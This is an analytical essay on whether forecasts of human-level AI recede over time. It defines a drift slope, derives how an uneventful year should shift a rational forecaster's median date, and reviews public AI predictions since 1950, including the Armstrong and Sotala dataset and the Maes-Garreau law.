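# Do AGI forecasts recede as the years pass? Tests of drift, and the record of 1960s technology forecasts

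## Forecast dates, horizons and the saying that AI is always twenty years away

Researchers have been predicting human-level AI since the first computers, and sceptics have long replied that it is always twenty (some say thirty) years away. People make the same joke about fusion power. The economist Quiggin (2026) put the two together this October in the subtitle of *The Singularity has been postponed*, above a book review he first wrote in 2005.

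In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2014) turns the saying that AI is always twenty years away into a testable claim. He says that people in the 1940s often expected machines with human-level general intelligence in about twenty years, and that the expected date has since been "receding at a rate of one year per year". Anyone can test this by collecting predictions and checking how the predicted year changes with the year in which the prediction was made. If the predicted years stayed the same, moved later by only a few months per calendar year, or moved earlier, the saying is wrong, at least for that period.

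The saying is a claim about forecasters, not directly about machines. Bostrom notes that the fact that some people expected AI too early doesn't show that AI is impossible or even far off, only that the pioneers underestimated the difficulty by some unknown amount. Forecasters could postpone a technology for sixty years and then see it arrive, or agree on a fixed date for sixty years and all be wrong.

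### Dates and horizons

Arguments about the saying often go wrong by confusing the predicted date with the horizon, which is the time between the forecast and that date. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do "within twenty years". His horizon was twenty years, and the *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of such predictions, gives his predicted date as 1985.

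Here is an invented example. Somebody asks Ann, Ben and Cara in 2000, in 2010 and again in 2020 when they expect human-level AI.

| Asked in | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2030 (30 years away) | 2030 (30 years away) | 2030 (30 years away) |
| 2010 | 2040 (30 years away) | 2030 (20 years away) | 2035 (25 years away) |
| 2020 | 2050 (30 years away) | 2030 (10 years away) | 2040 (20 years away) |

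Ann is the person in the joke. Ben never changed his mind. Cara is the one people would quarrel over: her date slipped by ten years, so a critic can fairly complain that she keeps postponing, and yet by her own account AI is ten years closer than it was when she started. Both remarks are true. (The drift slope, which the next section derives, puts a number on this: 1 for Ann, 0 for Ben and one half for Cara.)

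Short-range forecasts can recede too. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, concludes that Musk just pushed the date back. That is a fair reading of the dates, which moved two years in a little under two and a half years. But "smarter than any one human" and "anything digital" are not obviously the same target, and this problem is common when comparing forecasts.

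### Three milestones that people call human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the broad sense, is AI that matches people across almost all cognitive work. Forecasters need a stricter definition to pose a question that can be answered. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research institute RAND, treats AGI as a family of related concepts, and mostly uses the term for systems that do most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses one of the strictest current definitions, under which AGI is a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no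 more than five times the cost of the human labour.

Loose definitions of AGI matter too, because people use them in public claims. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, the head of Nvidia, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the journalist Musser describes how the term's meaning has slipped. He quotes Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who thinks AGI came with the first large language models, and Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before it was fashionable and wants a system that learns from far less data than people do. A forecaster who said "twenty-five years" in 1998 was about right by Agüera y Arcas's definition but too early by Bach's, since AGI in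 his sense has not yet arrived.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the milestone in the big surveys of AI researchers. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, count it as reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to consider whether this is feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it. An older survey definition, also called HLMI, required only a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is much easier. Sarma and colleagues mistakenly attach the older wording to the numbers that Grace and colleagues got with the newer one.

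*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI by its consequences, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gives more detailed conditions, any one of which would probably be enough. For example, AI might be able to perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it might be able to do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that goes on to transform the world. Karnofsky meant the term to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or HLMI. A system that only read papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments could be transformative while being useless at most other things.

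Mixing milestones can make forecasts appear to drift. If people in 1995 forecast when a machine would match a typical worker, and people in 2025 forecast when one would be better than everyone at everything, the later forecasts would give later dates even if nobody had changed their mind. Mixing milestones can also hide drift, because a forecaster whose date for the harder milestone keeps moving later can keep announcing the same year by switching to an easier one.

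Even forecasters who agree on what counts as AGI may be dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is in wide use, and when it affects productivity or the labour market. In American factories, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Someone who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no big effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right. The gaps may well be shorter for AI, since software spreads faster than electric motors did, but a list that mixes dates for AI's first existence with dates for its economic effects will show disagreements and trends that aren't there.

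### What a forecaster means by "2040"

When someone says that AGI will come in 2040, they could mean that they feel sure of 2040, that it's the single most likely year, or that it's the middle of a wide range. Careful forecasters avoid this ambiguity by giving a probability distribution, which shows how likely they think each possible year is. In practice a few points are enough, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2080. The year at the 50% mark is the median arrival date, and the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely to come before it as after it. From here on, a forecast's horizon is the time from the day it was made to its median arrival date.

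In that example, the 10% and 50% dates are ten years apart, and the 50% and 90% dates are forty years apart. Lopsided distributions like this are natural for dates, since AGI can't arrive before today but could take a very long time. Someone whose median is 2040 gives an even chance that 2040 will pass without AGI, so if it does, that alone is only weak evidence against their forecast.

Some forecasts give a range without a probability. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", as Open Philanthropy quotes him. That is roughly 13 to 30 years, and readers have to infer how likely he thought that range was.

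In their surveys, Grace and colleagues take three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent and fit a smooth curve through them, which gives a cumulative probability for every year. They then average the curves of all the respondents, and the group's median arrival date is the year in which the averaged curve reaches 50%. Perhaps hardly any of the respondents would give that date as their own median.

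Conditions attached to a question can also shift the median. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive before 2100, where arrival means that most panellists agree AGI exists. Assuming it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. This roughly puts the unconditional 50% date somewhere in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 median. The estimate is rough because the 80% figure and the dates are separate medians from a group, not one person's beliefs.

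Calibration is the standard for judging probabilities once the outcomes are known. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about 70% of the days when she said "70% chance of rain". Nobody can check this from one day, and AGI will arrive only once, if it arrives, so neither outcome in 2040 will show whether a forecast of "50% by 2040" was well calibrated. We can check the same person or method on many other questions and hope that the skill carries over. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved AGI forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field, and they doubt that accuracy on short-term questions guarantees much about an unprecedented event decades away.

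### Two popular explanations

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) gives the two most common explanations for why forecasters would keep saying twenty years, if the saying is true. One is that they pick a date 15 to 25 years out because it earns them credit for working on something important, while nobody can prove them wrong within their careers. The other, known as the Maes-Garreau law, is that they pick a date just before their own deaths, so that the technology arrives in time to save them. Armstrong and Sotala tested both explanations against a database of predictions, and the section on public predictions covers those tests.

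Neither explanation is flattering, and there are more innocent ones. Bostrom mentions the career point, but he also observes that two decades is near enough to be worth discussing and far enough off for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet picture clearly to have happened. A forecaster could sincerely believe that. Open Philanthropy suggests that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may tend to say 10 to 50 years, because without a clear path 10 years feels like the soonest reasonable answer. On that account, a steady horizon reflects ignorance rather than vanity. So even if forecast dates receded by exactly one year per year, that wouldn't tell us which explanation was true, and in some circumstances an honest forecaster would be right to move the date back that way.

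### Why the 1960s

Most AGI forecasts can't yet be tested for accuracy, as opposed to drift, because their dates haven't passed. Those that can be tested are a skewed sample, because only forecasts that named early dates can have failed while AGI hasn't arrived. Their failure is fairly weak evidence about the people who said 2050.

Armstrong and Sotala still give a reason to expect AI forecasts to be poor. Drawing on research into when experts perform well, they note that good judgment depends heavily on feedback, preferably quick, and that most people who predict AI never get any. The same is true of almost any technology forecast that runs for decades, so it makes sense to look at long-range forecasts that are old enough to check.

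The 1960s are the natural place to look because that was when people first made long-range technology forecasts systematically, using panels, questionnaires and long lists of inventions that had dates or could be given them. RAND asked panels of experts for such forecasts in 1964, and a few years later Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought likely by 2000. Those target dates have passed, so later researchers could check which forecasts had come true.

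Sarma and colleagues say that AGI is unprecedented, so historical analogies have limited value. I think this is right about the technology but less so about the forecasters. A list of forecasts from 1967 can show how well experts do when asked for dates some thirty years out, in fields where they know a lot and get almost no feedback, though it can't show how hard AGI is.

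## How to measure drift, and when a constant horizon is reasonable

With forecasts from several different years, the saying that AI is always twenty years away becomes a number. Plot each forecast as a point, with the date on which the forecaster made it, t, along the bottom and the median arrival date, M, up the side. Then fit a straight line through the points:

M = a + b·t

The drift slope b is the number of years the median arrival date moves per calendar year. The constant a only sets the height of the line. The horizon is M − t, so it changes by b − 1 years per calendar year. A slope of 1 keeps the horizon constant, a smaller slope shortens it and a larger one lengthens it. Musk's two guesses moved by two years in about two and a third, which gives a slope of roughly 0.86 if we generously treat them as medians for the same target.

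A year that passes without AGI is evidence, and how it should change the forecast date depends on how likely the forecaster thought AGI was in that year. We therefore can't assume that a slope of 0 is good forecasting or that a slope of 1 is a failure to learn.

### What an uneventful year should do to the median

Suppose a forecaster writes down her beliefs once and afterwards learns only whether the milestone has arrived. Let S(t) be the probability, under her original beliefs, that the milestone has not arrived by date t. S starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard h(t) is the chance per year of arrival at t, given no arrival before then. It equals −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls divided by its current value.

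When date t comes round with no arrival, she rules out every earlier date and scales up the rest of her distribution. The probability that the milestone still hasn't arrived by some later date m is now S(m)/S(t). Her new median is the date M at which this equals one half:

S(M) = S(t)/2

As t moves forward, the left side changes at the rate S′(M)·dM/dt and the right side at S′(t)/2. Replacing each S′ with −h·S gives

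h(M)·S(M)·dM/dt = h(t)·S(t)/2

and because S(M) equals S(t)/2, those terms cancel:

dM/dt = h(t)/h(M)

Her drift slope is the hazard now divided by the hazard at her median date. Statisticians use the same identity to study how long machine parts last and patients survive. Franco-Pereira, Lillo and Romo (2010), in *Characterization of Bathtub Distributions via Percentile Residual Life Functions*, write it as h(t)/h(t′) − 1 and credit it to a 1993 paper by Launer. They subtract 1 because they track the remaining lifetime, which corresponds to the horizon, rather than the date.

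If the hazard is constant, the slope is 1. The slope is below 1 if the forecaster thinks AGI is more likely per year around her median date than it is today, and above 1 if she thinks it is less likely. A hazard can't be negative, so the slope can't be either, and an uneventful year never moves the date earlier. A forecaster whose date does move earlier has learned something else, changed her mind for some other reason or made a mistake. The slope is 0 only if today's hazard is zero. Ben, who said 2030 in 2000, 2010 and 2020, either thought AGI had no chance of arriving before 2020 or got just enough good news to make up for the years without it.

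### Three forecasters who agree in 2025

Three invented forecasters, Dora, Emil and Fay, all give 2045 as their median in 2025. Dora's beliefs follow a normal distribution centred on 2045 with a standard deviation of 10 years, so she gives about a two-thirds chance to 2035 to 2055. Emil thinks the hazard is always about 3.5% a year, which halves S every twenty years. Fay uses the curve S = 20/(20 + t), where t is the number of years after 2025, so S reaches one half at t = 20.

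In 2035 AGI has not arrived, and nobody has learned anything else. Dora had given this an 84% chance. Her curve falls to half of that, 42%, in 2047, so her horizon is now 12 years. Emil's curve halves in twenty years from any starting point, so his date is now 2055. Fay's S is now 20/30, and her curve reaches half of that, 20/60, at t = 40, in 2065. The table continues the calculation for another ten years.

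| | Median in 2025 | Median in 2035 | Median in 2045 | Hazard in 2035 | Hazard at the 2035 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora (normal) | 2045 (20 years away) | 2047 (12 years away) | 2052 (7 years away) | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| Emil (constant hazard) | 2045 (20 years away) | 2055 (20 years away) | 2065 (20 years away) | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Fay (falling hazard) | 2045 (20 years away) | 2065 (30 years away) | 2085 (40 years away) | 3.3% | 1.7% |

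Fay's date recedes by two years per year, twice as fast as in the joke. All three forecasters applied the same rule to different beliefs, and none of them made a mistake, though someone who saw only the medians might call Dora disciplined and Fay evasive. Dora's slope also changes over time, so the slope of a line fitted to her answers would depend on which years it covered.

People seem to make adjustments like these without calculating. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, the psychologists Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) told 350 undergraduates how long something had lasted so far, or how much a film had earned, and asked them to predict the total. They compared the answers with the best possible guesses, calculated from real data on the assumption that the student had come across the thing at a random moment. For quantities that are roughly normally distributed, such as life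 spans, the best guess rises by less than one year for each year already lived. For terms in the US House of Representatives, it is the time served plus a constant, as with Emil. For film earnings, it is a fixed multiple, about one and a half times the earnings so far. The students' answers closely matched the best guesses in all three cases.

The students did worse on the reigns of pharaohs. They correctly added a constant to the time already served, but they thought reigns were much longer than they were. By the paper's formula, they added about 12 years when the historical data justified 6 to 7. A drift slope has the same limitation, because a forecaster can have exactly the right slope and still be wrong about the date by the same number of years every time.

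### Laplace's rule and the receding date

Fay's curve has a principled basis in the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance of an event from a record of trials. If n trials have all failed, and nothing else is known, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a study for Open Philanthropy that defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human at no greater cost. Davidson counted each year since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI began, as one failed trial. That gave 64 failures by 2020, and so a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance by 2036. The median arrival date was 65 years away. Each further year without AGI adds a year to that wait, so the median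 date moves two years later for every year that passes.

The forecast depends on what counts as one trial, though, and that choice is arbitrary. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will also have no earthquake, while Byron counts each year as a trial and gets 11/21. As the trials get shorter, the chance approaches one half. The paper recommends using this limit, which gives the chance of no event in the next t years, after T years without one, as 1/(1 + t/T). Fay's curve is this formula with T = 20, as if she had started waiting in 2005, and her horizon always equals the time she has already waited.

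Fay's hazard falls because she is unsure of it. She can believe that the chance of AGI is the same every year without knowing what that chance is, and each year without AGI makes the low values more plausible to her. *The Median Residual Lifetime*, an operations research paper, shows in general terms that a mixture of constant hazards, weighted by a gamma distribution (a standard bell-like but lopsided curve), produces a median remaining lifetime that grows in a straight line as time passes. The paper gives the lengths of labour strikes as an example.

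Davidson rejects the plain Laplace rule for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which nobody should have believed in 1956. The proposed replacement, a "semi-informative prior", starts from a first-trial probability of 1/N, chosen by comparison with other ambitious research projects and technologies. A second number, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds that starting view. After n failures the chance for the next trial is

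1/(N + n/v)

Davidson's central choice for N, with a year as the trial, is 300. If v is 1, this gives AGI about a 4% chance by 2036, and the median date in 2020 is more than 360 years away, compared with 65 under Laplace's rule. The drift slope is 2 in both cases. Changing v does change the slope, which tends towards 2 raised to the power 1/v. At v = 0.5, the lower end of the range Davidson prefers, the date eventually recedes by four years each year. At a very large v, the forecaster hardly learns from failure, and the slope is close to Emil's 1.

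These models deliberately leave out all evidence about how close AI researchers are to AGI, which Davidson acknowledges is the most important evidence for some people. But the definition of a trial can take some real-world conditions into account. If a trial is a given percentage increase in the computing power used to train the largest systems, each year contains many trials when that computing power grows fast. The yearly hazard can then rise even while the chance per trial falls. This definition raises Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%.

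Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In those models the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. Someone who believed such a model would see the horizon shrink for years and then grow. Franco-Pereira and colleagues report a result of Launer's that the remaining lifetime reaches its minimum before the hazard (here, the yearly chance of success) reaches its maximum. So this forecaster's horizon would start to grow while the yearly chance was still rising, because her median date would already lie beyond the peak, where she expects the chance to be lower.

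### How long a constant horizon stays reasonable

A constant hazard is the simplest model of waiting, and its standard example is radioactive decay, as Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains. An atom that has survived for a century is no closer to decaying than a new one. To apply this model to AGI, a forecaster has to be sure of the rate and believe that AGI depends on something like a lucky insight, which could come in any year and which failed years bring no nearer.

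That last condition is hard to keep up. A twenty-year horizon implies a hazard of about 3.5% a year, which gives a 50% chance that nothing happens in twenty years and about a 9% chance that nothing happens in seventy, the time since the Dartmouth workshop. A hazard of 1% a year gives seventy empty years a 50% chance, so those years favour the 1% view by more than five to one. A forecaster who started with even odds between the two rates would have begun with a horizon of about 35 years and would now have one of nearly 60. Keeping a twenty-year horizon for a decade or two is unremarkable, but keeping it for seventy years takes either great confidence in the rate or a steady supply of good news.

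Actual forecasters see new systems, so their slopes mix the effect of AGI not arriving with the effect of everything else they learn. A constant horizon could come from a forecaster like Emil, who learned nothing, or from one like Fay, whose date would have receded by two years per year if progress hadn't pulled it back. AI Impacts remarks in *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* that some reasonable prior distributions look the same after time has passed. Remarks like this are correct, but they don't establish that any actual forecaster had such a prior.

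### Testing the revisions

Judging a slope requires knowing what the forecaster believed about the hazard. We can avoid this by asking the forecaster every January for the probability that AGI arrives by a fixed year, such as 2040. If she expects her number to be higher next January, she should raise it now. Her probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she is to hold each. Mathematicians call this the martingale property, and Augenblick and Rabin (2019) build their tests on it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*.

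It follows that successive revisions should be uncorrelated. Suppose her probability goes from 30% to 35%, 40%, 45% and 50%. Any one of those steps is fine, but if she does this regularly, on many questions, she is taking in news too slowly and could have moved further at the start. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) looked for this pattern in forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of the 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, even though the forecasters had professional reasons to be accurate.

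Nordhaus (1985), in a working paper with the same title, calls a series of forecasts of one event "fixed-horizon forecasts". This differs from a constant horizon because the event stays fixed and the distance to it shrinks. Most studies of forecasting compare predictions of different events, such as each year's growth forecast for the following year. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, applied the single-event method to about 1,200 adjustments that four major forecasters and their consensus made between 1978 and 1982.

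A test of AGI forecasts must also account for the chance that AGI arrives between one forecast and the next. In 2025 Emil gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2045. If AGI hasn't come by 2035, he gives 29%. This fall wasn't predictable in 2025, because there was also a 29% chance that AGI would come by 2035, which would have raised his probability to 100%. Averaging the two possibilities, 0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29%, gives 50% again. Real forecast records cover only the case where AGI didn't arrive, so anyone testing them must first subtract the fall that non-arrival explains. Over a single year this is usually small. If someone gives 50% by 2040 and 2% for this year alone, an uneventful year should lower her forecast to 49%.

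The record of AI forecasts is short for this kind of test. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) charts the changing dates of fifteen forecasters and platforms, but groups them at only four points in time, which gives each at most three revisions and two pairs of consecutive revisions to correlate. Group averages can also create false signs of drift. If half of a panel revises in January and the other half in July, both in response to the same news, the average moves twice in the same direction even though each member moved once and by the right amount.

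Augenblick and Rabin offer another check, which compares how much a forecaster's probabilities move with how much she learns. They add up the squares of her changes in probability. For a question that eventually resolves, this total should on average equal p(1 − p), where p is her first probability, or 0.25 for someone who starts at 50%. Across nearly 300 geopolitical questions answered by more than 3,000 people, the movement was 20% too large on average. The check is weak for one person on one question. Its simplest form rejects a forecaster who starts at 50% only when her total passes 5, which would take 500 changes of ten percentage points. No single record can fail for moving too little, so the check could never detect a forecaster like Ben.

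### Why dates are harder to test than probabilities

A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, which gives a scale for judging its movements, but dates have no such limits. Augenblick and Rabin prove that for any sequence of expected values, however wild, there are circumstances in which a rational person would very probably report it. If a forecaster jumps from 2030 to 2060 and back, we can't tell from her dates alone whether she is erratic or has a very wide distribution and is getting important news.

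Medians have their own problem, since even a perfectly rational forecaster can expect their median to move. In 2025 Emil's median is 2045, and he knows that by 2035 he will either have a median of 2055 or know when AGI arrived. The average of these outcomes falls between 2047 and 2048, later than his current median. The mean arrival date doesn't shift in this way. Emil's is about 2054, and the same calculation with means gives 2054 again.

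The mean date often doesn't exist. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* explains that any chance that AGI never comes leaves the mean undefined, which is one reason forecasters give medians. Fay's mean is infinite even though she is sure that AGI will come eventually, because her curve falls so slowly. The median can also be very distant or undefined. Davidson's central estimate gives AGI only a 20% chance by 2100, so its median lies in a later century, and a person who thinks AGI will probably never come has no median.

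We also can't infer a forecaster's full probability distribution from a series of medians. Lillo (2005), in *On the median residual lifetime and its aging properties*, notes that the median remaining lifetime, unlike the mean remaining lifetime, doesn't determine the whole distribution. Two forecasters could give the same median every year for decades and disagree about the chance of AGI in the next five years.

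### What can fake drift

The simplest way to get false drift is to ask different people each time. Suppose a survey in 2000 reaches ten enthusiasts who all predict AGI in 2030. In 2020 it reaches the same ten, who still say 2030, and ten sceptics who have always said 2070. The average date has moved from 2030 to 2050, a slope of 1, although nobody has changed their mind. Something similar happens when early forecasts come from public statements and later ones from questionnaires, since people who volunteer predictions may be unusually hopeful. Following the same individuals avoids the problem but gives much smaller samples.

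Combining forecasts of different milestones can also look like drift. Fitting a separate line for each definition removes the jump between definitions, but loosely matched definitions are harder to correct for. FutureSearch admits that treating some of its forecasters' definitions as the same is a bit of a stretch. It also rounds forecast dates, so a forecast from January 2026 can appear as late 2025. This matters when forecasts are close together, because if two made four months apart are treated as six months apart, the slope comes out a third too small.

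The last confound is harder to remove, because people collect AGI forecasts only while AGI hasn't arrived. Imagine a hundred worlds in which Emil is right about the hazard. By 2035 AGI has come in 29 of them, and nobody asks him for a date any more. In the other 71, he has moved his forecast ten years later. Every record that still exists therefore contains a receding date, even though Emil was perfectly calibrated. The choice of technology adds to this effect. People tell the joke about AI and fusion power because neither has arrived, and they would have stopped telling it about a technology that arrived roughly on time. We should therefore expect some drift in forecasts for any technology that people still joke about.

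## Public predictions of human-level AI since 1950

The longest record of AI forecasts consists of statements people chose to make in public, in lectures, papers, books and interviews. It begins in 1950 with the mathematician Alan Turing, who expected that by 2000 a computer would pass for a human with about 30% of the people who questioned it. Lists of AI predictions usually start with his, although a machine could pass for a human this often and still be useless at most jobs.

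Forecasts from the next two decades had much shorter horizons. Herbert Simon's "within twenty years" is the best known, and it shows how double-counting can create apparent drift. *Timeline of AI timelines* lists it under 1965, while Open Philanthropy dates the same sentence to 1960. Counting these as two forecasts gives predicted dates of 1980 and 1985, a drift slope of 1. Simon may not have meant human-level AI in today's sense, since he went on to say that people would keep their greatest advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services.

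I. J. Good moved his date later. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for machines that could tackle the hardest problems of science. In 1970 he guessed about 1994, give or take ten years, for a machine far beyond any human intellect. If we treat these as one target, his date moved sixteen years later in eight years, a slope of 2, the same as Fay's in the previous section. In 1965 he wrote that a machine far beyond any human intellect would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which gives only a latest date for his median.

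Some famous optimistic predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied having said it, and the article's author, Brad Darrach, carelessly misnamed Turing "Ronald". Sceptics left almost no predictions that can be plotted by date. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, which is too vague to convert into a year.

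### Ninety-five dates from 257 predictions

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 from 1950 to 2012, which Armstrong and Sotala analysed. "Prediction" was defined broadly enough to include an argument that computers can't think because they have no bodies. Only 95 of the 257 gave some kind of timeline for human-level AI.

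Few of the 95 predictions included a year with a 50% probability, so Armstrong reduced each one to a single "median" date by his own rules. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If the source was a survey, he took the median expert's answer and counted it as one prediction. If someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged, reasoning that the list had about as many of one as of the other.

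The midpoint rule can produce odd results. In 1977 the AI pioneer John McCarthy said that AI would take "five to 500 years", which the rule would turn into a forecast of 2229. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* points out that people who say "in about 100 years" and people who say "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same thing, but the rule could put their forecasts fifty years apart.

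Armstrong and Sotala then calculated how many years ahead each prediction put human-level AI. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). This is the main evidence for the saying that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, repeated the finding as a strong tendency.

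This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly two-thirds of the predictions lay outside that range, and forecasts from the same period often differed by fifty years. In 2007 the AI developer Peter Voss predicted human-level AI in less than ten years, according to AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI*. Armstrong predicted 2207 that same year, and he lists this prediction among the 95 in *AI timeline prediction data*, though by 2012 he no longer stood by it.

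The count also pools six decades, so we can't tell from it whether the horizon stayed constant. If everyone had said ten years in the 1960s, twenty in the 1980s and thirty in the 2000s, the pooled average would be near twenty even though the horizon had grown. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2014 paper as showing that experts in early surveys put AGI about two decades away "regardless of when asked". Most of the 95 predictions were also individual public statements rather than survey answers.

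### Predictions and the forecaster's own death

The Maes-Garreau law is based on a second-hand account. Pattie Maes of MIT reportedly collected public predictions of when people would be able to copy their minds into computers, and found that each person's date fell around their own seventieth birthday. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, heard this account and proposed the law in 2007. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports that the data no longer exist.

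Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of these (22%) put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. An earlier count in the post *AI timeline predictions* (Armstrong, 2012) was 6 out of 37. An analysis in the comments on that post took the first prediction of each of 46 people and assumed that they would live to 80, or to their current age if they were older. Of these predictions, 19 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 27 put it after the forecaster's death. This would be surprising if people chose dates early enough for AI to save them from dying.

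A second test uses the forecasters' ages. If everyone predicted that human-level AI would arrive at the end of their own life, a forecaster aged 30 would say fifty years and one aged 60 would say twenty, so horizons would shrink by a year for each year of age. In AI Impacts' version of the data, the correlation between age and horizon is −0.017, which is practically zero. Both tests are small, but they use different methods and give the same result. AI Impacts adds that the law could still hold for technologies that would directly save a person from dying, such as the mind-copying that Maes asked about, which human-level AI wouldn't necessarily do.

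### The column that didn't record expertise

In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala concluded that no category of forecaster stood out. Their most quoted finding was that experts and non-experts make the same predictions, so expertise seemed to add nothing.

Armstrong and Sotala had misread their spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether someone was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with options such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The "expert authority" label appeared on 62 entries, the same as the number of supposed experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made this mistake.

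"Expert authority" apparently covered experts who gave no reasons beyond their own judgment, and also non-experts who relied on what experts had said. An AI researcher who built a model was therefore classed as a non-expert. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber and Good all appeared in both groups, because they had made several predictions and justified them differently. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, as an expert.

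Grace found about ten clearly misclassified names among the 95 entries and thought another thirty were dubious for other reasons. The two groups of forecasters overlap too much to support any conclusion about expertise. The misclassification doesn't affect the clustering, though, because 34 of the 95 predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead however we divide the forecasters.

Armstrong then redid the comparison for Grace's post, using AI Impacts' grouping of people by what they worked on. "AGI researchers" here are people who work specifically on general intelligence.

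| Group | Predicted AI 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

These groups differ in the order one might expect, but they are tiny. The percentages are consistent with groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 statements, so the 13% for "others" is one person. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency to predict 10 to 25 years in every group except the last. But this range is about 50% wider than the original 16 to 25 and contains the same 36% of predictions, so the peak is less sharp than it appeared in the 2012 paper.

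### Why failed predictions resemble the rest

By 2012 the dates of 15 predictions had passed without human-level AI. The horizons of these failed predictions had much the same distribution as those of the whole collection, so Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors.

AI Impacts objects that short-range predictions are overrepresented among those that have already failed. It gives a hypothetical example in which people always divide their predictions equally between ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. Here is that example at the end of 2010, assuming one prediction of each length per decade.

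| Year of prediction | Ten years ahead | Twenty years ahead | Thirty years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

Six predictions have failed, three with a horizon of ten years, two of twenty and one of thirty. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but a third of all the predictions. The failures therefore look hastier than the rest, even though forecasters' habits did not change.

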